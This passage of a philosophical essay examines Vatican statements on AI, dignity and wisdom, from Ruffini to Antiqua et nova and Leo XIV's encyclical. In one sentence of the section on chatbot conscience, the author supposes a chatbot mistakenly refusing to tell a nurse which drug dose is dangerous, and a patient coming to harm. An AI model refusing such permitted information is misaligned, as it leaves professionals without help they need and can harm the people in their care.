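But the claim that AI produces nothing new is false. Seven months after the address, the Vatican itself wrote in *Antiqua et nova* that AI can generate new "artifacts" with a speed and skill that often match or exceed those of humans. Mathematics provided a much stronger example on 6 October 2026, when, as Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse*, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns networks in which every point needs one of a fixed number of colours, and every link has a rule by which the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. Roughly, it says that unless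 P = NP, which most experts doubt, no efficient method can always distinguish networks where some colouring obeys nearly all the rules from networks where every colouring breaks nearly all of them. The proof means that, again unless P = NP, no efficient method can do even slightly better than the standard ones at finding approximate solutions to many hard problems. According to Aaronson, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

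Every proof a human has written rearranges existing symbols according to known rules. A defender of Francis could say the same of the machine's proof, but that wouldn't show what machines lack.

Ruffini's phrase "statistical gamble" is a little more accurate, but it fits an unchecked chatbot answer better than a proof. Aaronson reports that OpenAI's release included a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. If a program finds a valid proof in one attempt out of 1,000, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 5,000 is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. If a checker rejects all the invalid proofs, any proof that passes is valid, even though each attempt was a gamble.

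Nobody has a checker like this for wisdom. On the most plausible reading of Ruffini's claim, wisdom concerns what is worth doing and why, while calculation finds means to ends that someone has already chosen. The proof of the conjecture does not settle whether a student should spend her twenties on problems that a machine may solve first.

Chatbots can discuss ends too, though. If the student asks one, it may well give her more sensible advice than her supervisor does. To answer this objection, Ruffini's defender has to say that wisdom is more than good advice and belongs to someone who has to live with the result, which a chatbot does not. The theologian Anna Rowlands (2026) made a related point when she presented Leo XIV's encyclical, saying that human limits are part of how we learn compassion and grow in a wisdom that is more than knowledge.

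This supports the claim that a machine isn't wise, but not Ruffini's stronger statement that true wisdom "cannot come from machines and algorithms". People get wisdom from the Book of Proverbs, which has no life of its own either. Ruffini could answer that wise people wrote Proverbs, and that anything wise in a chatbot's advice came from the people whose writing trained it. That is probably true of most such advice now, but it will become less true if developers increasingly train models on the results of the models' own attempts.

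### A chatbot that refuses

A man asks a chatbot to write anonymous messages to frighten his former wife. It refuses on the grounds that the messages would harm her. This looks like conscience, because the program has classified an act as wrong and not done it.

Parents train their children, and nobody thinks an adult's conscience is fake for that reason, so it is a weak objection that the company trained the chatbot to refuse. The chatbot might agree on another attempt, but people are inconsistent too.

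The better reply is that conscience requires someone who can answer for the act. Ruiz, Ruffini's deputy, asked who decides, verifies, answers and takes responsibility when the media use AI. If a chatbot mistakenly refuses to tell a nurse what dose of a drug is dangerous and a patient is harmed, the company or the nurse may have to answer for it, but the chatbot has nothing to lose. People often suffer for following their conscience. According to Vatican News, Cardinal Stephen Chow told the Hong Kong meeting that he had felt peace whenever he spoke from his conscience, "even when attacked".

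This reply serves Ruffini's practical purpose well, because it means that a company cannot pass its responsibility to its chatbot. But it does not show that a program is incapable of moral judgement. A six-year-old can see that hitting her brother is wrong years before a court would hold her responsible for it, so it is possible to make a moral judgement without being fully responsible.

Whether a machine could ever be responsible for its actions may depend on whether it could be conscious. Italian uses one word, *coscienza*, for both conscience and consciousness. Il Sussidiario's *PAPA AL G7/ E intelligenza artificiale* objects to treating AI purely as an ethical problem about how to use a tool, and asks whether it could become conscious. Francis told the G7 only that AI "is not another human being", which is true but does not answer the question. Ruffini's surviving statements do not discuss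 machine consciousness.

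## Human dignity and the 2025 note Antiqua et nova

According to Radio Veritas Asia, Ruffini ended his Hong Kong speech by calling for communication that honours human dignity. He does not explain what he meant by dignity in any of his surviving statements. The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith set out the Church's definition in *Dignitas Infinita* (2024), a declaration that Pope Francis approved ten months before *Antiqua et nova* appeared.

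### What the Church means by dignity

Ontological dignity is the worth a person has simply by being human. According to paragraph 7 of the declaration, people have this worth because they exist and are "willed, created, and loved by God". People also speak of moral dignity, which depends on how they use their freedom, social dignity, which depends on their living conditions, and existential dignity, which depends on whether they experience their own life as worthy. A torturer loses his moral dignity, and extreme poverty deprives a family of social dignity, but both keep all their ontological dignity. For the same reason, the declaration opposes the death penalty even for the worst criminals.

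Dignity also differs from respect for ability. A surgeon earns her colleagues' respect by operating well and may lose it when her hands begin to shake. She keeps her ontological dignity because nobody granted it to her for her "gifts or qualities" (paragraph 15), so nobody can withdraw it. Some philosophers reserve dignity for those who can reason, but the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith objects in paragraph 24 that this would leave out unborn children, people with mental disabilities and old people who depend on others. The Dicastery holds that belonging to the human species is enough.

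The dicastery claims that reason alone can recognise this dignity, but most of its grounds are religious. It offers one argument that a non-believer could use. If worth depended on ability, someone would have to judge who had enough ability, and those judgements would be arbitrary. This is a good reason to treat everyone as having equal worth, though it doesn't show that they do.

### The argument of the note

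In *Antiqua et nova*, the Vatican applied this idea to AI. It starts in paragraphs 10 to 12 with the functional view of intelligence, illustrated by the Turing test, which a machine passes if a person cannot tell its behaviour from a human's. The Vatican objects that such a test covers only certain intellectual tasks and ignores how the machine produces its answers. It concludes that AI can perform sophisticated tasks but cannot think.

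*Antiqua et nova* presents an alternative account of intelligence in paragraphs 13 to 29. In this account, human intelligence includes both a direct grasp of truth and step-by-step reasoning, a distinction the Vatican takes from the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas. It belongs to beings who are body and soul together (16), who learn with and through other people (18), and who want to know why things are as they are (21). One example of this intelligence is a friend knowing the right word to say (27).

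Antiqua et nova then compares human intelligence with AI in paragraphs 30 to 33. A person's intelligence grows through bodily experience, including illness, reconciliation and even sunsets, while an AI system learns from recorded data. This difference is real, but the note mostly assumes that it limits what a machine can come to understand. The note's description of AI was also a little out of date. In paragraph 8, the Vatican describes AI systems as typically built for limited functions such as translating, classifying images or answering questions, but by January 2025 a single chatbot could do all three.

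Paragraph 34 of *Antiqua et nova* warns that if people treat human and artificial intelligence as nearly the same, they may start to value one another by the work each can do. This doesn't follow logically, because someone can believe that a calculator and an accountant do the same sum and still believe that only the accountant matters. Paragraph 68 better describes the danger, which is more practical. As machines do more, human labour may lose its economic value, and employers who care only about efficiency will treat people as a cost to cut. A translator who loses her job to a program may well feel worthless, although the Church holds that her worth is unchanged.

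### Empathy, false persons and deepfakes

*Antiqua et nova* states flatly in paragraph 61 that no AI application can genuinely experience empathy. The Vatican argues that an emotion is more than a facial expression or a phrase, because it reflects how a whole person, body included, relates to the world. It adds that empathy requires recognising someone else as unique and understanding even their silences. Software could learn to respond well to silences, but nobody has a reliable test for whether it would experience anything.

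*Antiqua et nova* says that people should never misrepresent AI as a person, and that doing so for fraud is a grave wrong (62). This rule would apply to a company that gives its automated helpline a woman's name and a fake typing delay, even if customers get correct answers. The Vatican is particularly worried about children, who may come to treat teachers as dispensers of information because they are used to chatbots (60). AI can be good for lonely people if it helps them form connections with others, but a relationship with AI instead of other people is only a "lifeless image" (63).

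The Vatican distinguishes errors that a system generates by accident from deepfakes that people make to deceive or harm (86–87). It says that deepfakes can leave "real wounds" in their victims' dignity. Victims cannot lose that dignity, but others can violate it by failing to treat them as their worth demands. Tornielli (2024) reported in *New Vatican document lists ‘grave violations’ of human dignity* that *Dignitas infinita* ends with a list of such violations, including digital violence. Classmates who circulate a fake nude picture of a girl wrong her because she is still worth as much as before.

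Deepfakes also harm people who never appear in them, because viewers begin to doubt genuine recordings too (88). The Vatican therefore asks everyone who shares AI-generated material, not just experts, to check it first (89).

### How close Ruffini is to the note

No known speech by Ruffini cites *Antiqua et nova*, though he had opportunities after it appeared, especially in the long speech in Hong Kong. Reporters could have left a citation out. His claims are still close to the note's.

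| Ruffini | *Antiqua et nova* | Main difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence "cannot be artificial" (2025) | AI is a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it (35) | The note has a full account of human intelligence; Ruffini's reason is that AI is calculation |
| True wisdom cannot come from machines (2025) | Experiences such as illness can lead to wisdom, and no device working only with data can match them (33) | The note gives a reason |
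| Technology will never replace encounter and gratuitous love (2024) | AI "cannot currently replicate" authentic relationships (32) | Ruffini rules it out for ever; this passage of the note covers only the present |
| The risks come from owners, programmers and users (2025) | People are responsible, but may lose control of systems that learn independently (39, 45) | The note admits a problem that Ruffini leaves out |
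| AI may make lonely people lonelier (2024) | AI can connect people or isolate them (58) | Very little |

The most likely reason is that Ruffini and the note both draw on Francis. The Vatican presents the note as a response to his call for "wisdom of heart" (5). The note also repeats his remark that the word "intelligence" can mislead (35) and his distinction between a choice and a decision (46). Ruffini may still have drawn on the note itself before he spoke in Hong Kong, since his own staff had written about it.

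One of them was Andrea Tornielli, the dicastery's editorial director, whose commentary appeared in L'Osservatore Romano ten days after the note. Tornielli (2025), in *AI*, calls the name "artificial intelligence" misleading. He writes that AI performs tasks but does not think, and that moral responsibility stays with the people who design and use it. All of this is in the note, but Tornielli is more categorical. The Vatican wrote that AI "cannot currently replicate" moral discernment, but he drops "currently" and adds that AI lacks everything "truly and profoundly human". He also leaves out the argument that a person's worth does not depend on skills, which is a pity because it is the part of the note that no improvement in machines could weaken.

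Ruffini's most distinctive addition is the value of slowness. Radio Veritas Asia reports that in Hong Kong he called it a source of depth and meaning, and recalled Cardinal Martini's teaching that God communicates gradually, through history. He said that true efficiency means drawing the deepest human meaning from the time we have, rather than doing more in less time. He had already opened his May 2024 speech by remarking that days are so frantic, sometimes uselessly so, that people feel they never have time. The note discusses speed mainly as a problem for workers who must keep up with machines (67). Ruffini's point applies even when nobody is forcing the pace, for example to someone who reads a summary of a novel instead of the novel. But slowness doesn't always add depth or meaning. For example, a patient who waits three days for a translation of a hospital letter gains nothing from the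 wait.

Ruffini also said more about how platform owners use their power. *Antiqua et nova* warns that a few companies control the main AI applications (53). Ruffini described the effect on readers, who end up in "filter bubbles" where commercial or ideological interests determine what each person sees. In May 2024 he asked for a media ecosystem that neither sells us nor buys us. That June he raised the question of making platforms interoperable, which suggests a remedy. One of the main scholarly criticisms of the note is that it offers too few remedies. Alexander Filipović, professor of social ethics at the University of Vienna, praises its "modern and sensitive anthropology" but asks what anyone can do to democratise AI and make it a public good.

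### If worth does not depend on ability

It seems inconsistent for Ruffini and the Vatican to argue against machines by naming abilities that machines lack, such as empathy and moral discernment, when the Church holds that dignity does not rest on abilities. Leo XIV made the problem clearer on 5 December 2025 by tying dignity to things that a woman in a coma cannot do. He told a conference that human dignity lies in the capacity to reflect, choose freely, love freely and enter into authentic relationships, according to the Italian text quoted by the Governorate of Vatican City State (2025).

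Some readers have understood the note in a similar way. *An Asian Reading of "Antiqua et Nova"* (Travagnin 2026) takes it to treat intelligence and relationality as "defining features of humanhood". An Anglican critic writing on Substack as cadoyle objects that intelligence "is not the locus of personhood", and bases personhood instead on relationships, embodiment and a share in God's life. But relationships raise the same problem as intelligence, because the woman in the coma cannot take part in them either.

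Much of the inconsistency disappears if we separate how others must treat a person from what that person can do. A newborn has full dignity, but nobody would ask her to decide whether to release a prisoner. Ruffini can therefore say that a chatbot is unfit to judge or console because it lacks certain abilities, without implying that people who also lack them have less worth.

That still doesn't explain why the woman in the coma has dignity and the chatbot has none. The best Catholic reply defines a person as an "individual substance of a rational nature", an old definition that the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith repeats in paragraph 9 of its declaration. On this view, the woman has dignity because reasoning and loving belong to her nature as a human being, even while an injury prevents them. *Antiqua et nova* also describes the capacity for understanding as intrinsic to human nature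 "whether exercised well or poorly" (15), and Leo's sentence makes sense if he meant "capacity" in this way. A defender can add that a chatbot is an artefact people built for their own purposes, and that performing well does not give it a rational nature.

This reply is coherent, but it requires two strong assumptions: that living things have natures, and that belonging to a kind gives a being worth even if she will never do what is typical of that kind. The philosopher Peter Singer rejects the second, arguing that species alone is no more morally relevant than race. The reply also still relies on ability, since it treats the capacity for reason as what makes human nature special.

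An essay published by AI and Faith similarly objects that the note seems to compare people at their best with AI as it is, since human beings have a troubled relationship with truth and are not all committed to caring for the world. The Vatican could reply that it was describing what people are capable of, not how they behave, but a fair comparison would then also have to consider what machines might become capable of. The essay also objects that the note's contrast between human and machine overlooks the great deal of hidden human labour on which current AI depends.

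Antiqua et nova is ambiguous about whether a machine could ever feel empathy and answer for its actions. The Vatican writes of "inherent limitations" in paragraph 31 but of what AI cannot "currently" do in paragraph 32. If a future machine had both abilities, Ruffini's argument about communication would no longer exclude it, because it would have a self to give. The main strength of the Church's position is that human dignity would be unaffected, since it never depended on people being cleverer or kinder than everything else.

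It is harder to say whether the machine would have dignity of its own. *Dignitas infinita* reserves the word for human beings, while granting other creatures a value that doesn't depend on their usefulness (28). But its definition of a person in paragraph 9 does not mention the human species, and Catholic theologians have long applied that definition to angels. A Catholic who became convinced that a machine was a rational subject, not just a good imitation of one, would therefore have some reason to call it a person. Theologians already disagree about the related question of whether AI can be an image of God. *Artificial Intelligence as Instrument, Imago Dei or Figura Hominis?* (Jiménez-Rodríguez, 2026) identifies three positions: that AI is an instrument and can never be an image of God, that it is an image of human beings, and that it could become an image of God.

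### Leo XIV's message and encyclical

Unlike Ruffini, Leo XIV has cited the note directly. In June 2025 he said that access to data is not intelligence, then quoted the note's statement that intelligence involves openness to "the ultimate questions of life", as McLellan reports. That November he cited paragraph 37 to support the view that human inventions come from a creativity God has given people. He added that innovation can be a way of taking part in God's act of creation (Holy See Press Office, 2025).

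Leo XIV's message for World Communications Day, *Preserving Human Voices and Faces*, dated 24 January 2026, begins instead with the ancient words for a person. The Greek word, *prosopon*, means "face", and he connects the Latin word with sound, although modern linguists doubt that derivation. He writes that faces and voices are sacred because they carry a reflection of God's love. This bases human worth on being loved, not on any ability, so it avoids the difficulty in his December speech. He can't mean that someone without a voice has less worth. His argument also doesn't count against software that recreates a cancer patient's lost voice at her request, since his complaint about deepfakes is that people make them without consent.

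Several of Ruffini's themes from Hong Kong reappear in Leo's message six weeks later. Leo writes that social media algorithms reward quick emotions and penalise the slower effort to understand, that they group people into bubbles, and that a "handful of companies" are behind AI. It is unclear whether Ruffini influenced the pope, the pope influenced him, or both relied on the same advisers. Leo goes further than Ruffini on chatbots, warning that because they are always available and excessively "affectionate", they can become "hidden architects of our emotional states".

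Leo's most useful change is to make the central question what people can achieve by using machines wisely, "not what machines can or will be able to do." A student who has a chatbot write all her essays learns little about writing, even if the essays are good. Like Ruffini's later warning against letting machines think for us, this argument holds however good the machines become.

Leo also asks media companies to label AI-generated content clearly, developers to be open about the design principles behind their models, and schools to teach AI literacy. He wants regulation to protect people from becoming emotionally attached to chatbots. These requests partly answer Filipović's question about what to do, but the message contains no plan for reducing the power of the few companies.

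On 22 May 2026 Leo received the participants in a conference on the message. Ruffini's dicastery had organised the conference with the Dicastery for Culture and Education, one of the two departments that issued *Antiqua et nova*. In his address (Holy See Press Office, *Audience with participants in the International Conference “Preserving Human Voices and Faces”*, 2026), the pope repeated that the challenge is "not technological, but anthropological", meaning that it concerns what human beings are, and hoped that his coming encyclical would help answer it. He also said that the human heart cannot understand its worth apart from the heart of Christ. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in *Dignitas infinita* that human dignity is "fully recognizable even by reason alone". He may have meant only that faith shows people their worth more fully. If he meant it literally, the Church has much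 less to offer a secular lawmaker who wants a reason to protect people from AI.

The encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, came out three days later. Its subject is "safeguarding the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence", and Leo XIV had signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). In *Rerum novarum*, Leo XIII had defended industrial workers' rights to a just wage and to form associations. By signing on that anniversary, Leo XIV placed AI among the questions of work and economic power that the Church has addressed since 1891.
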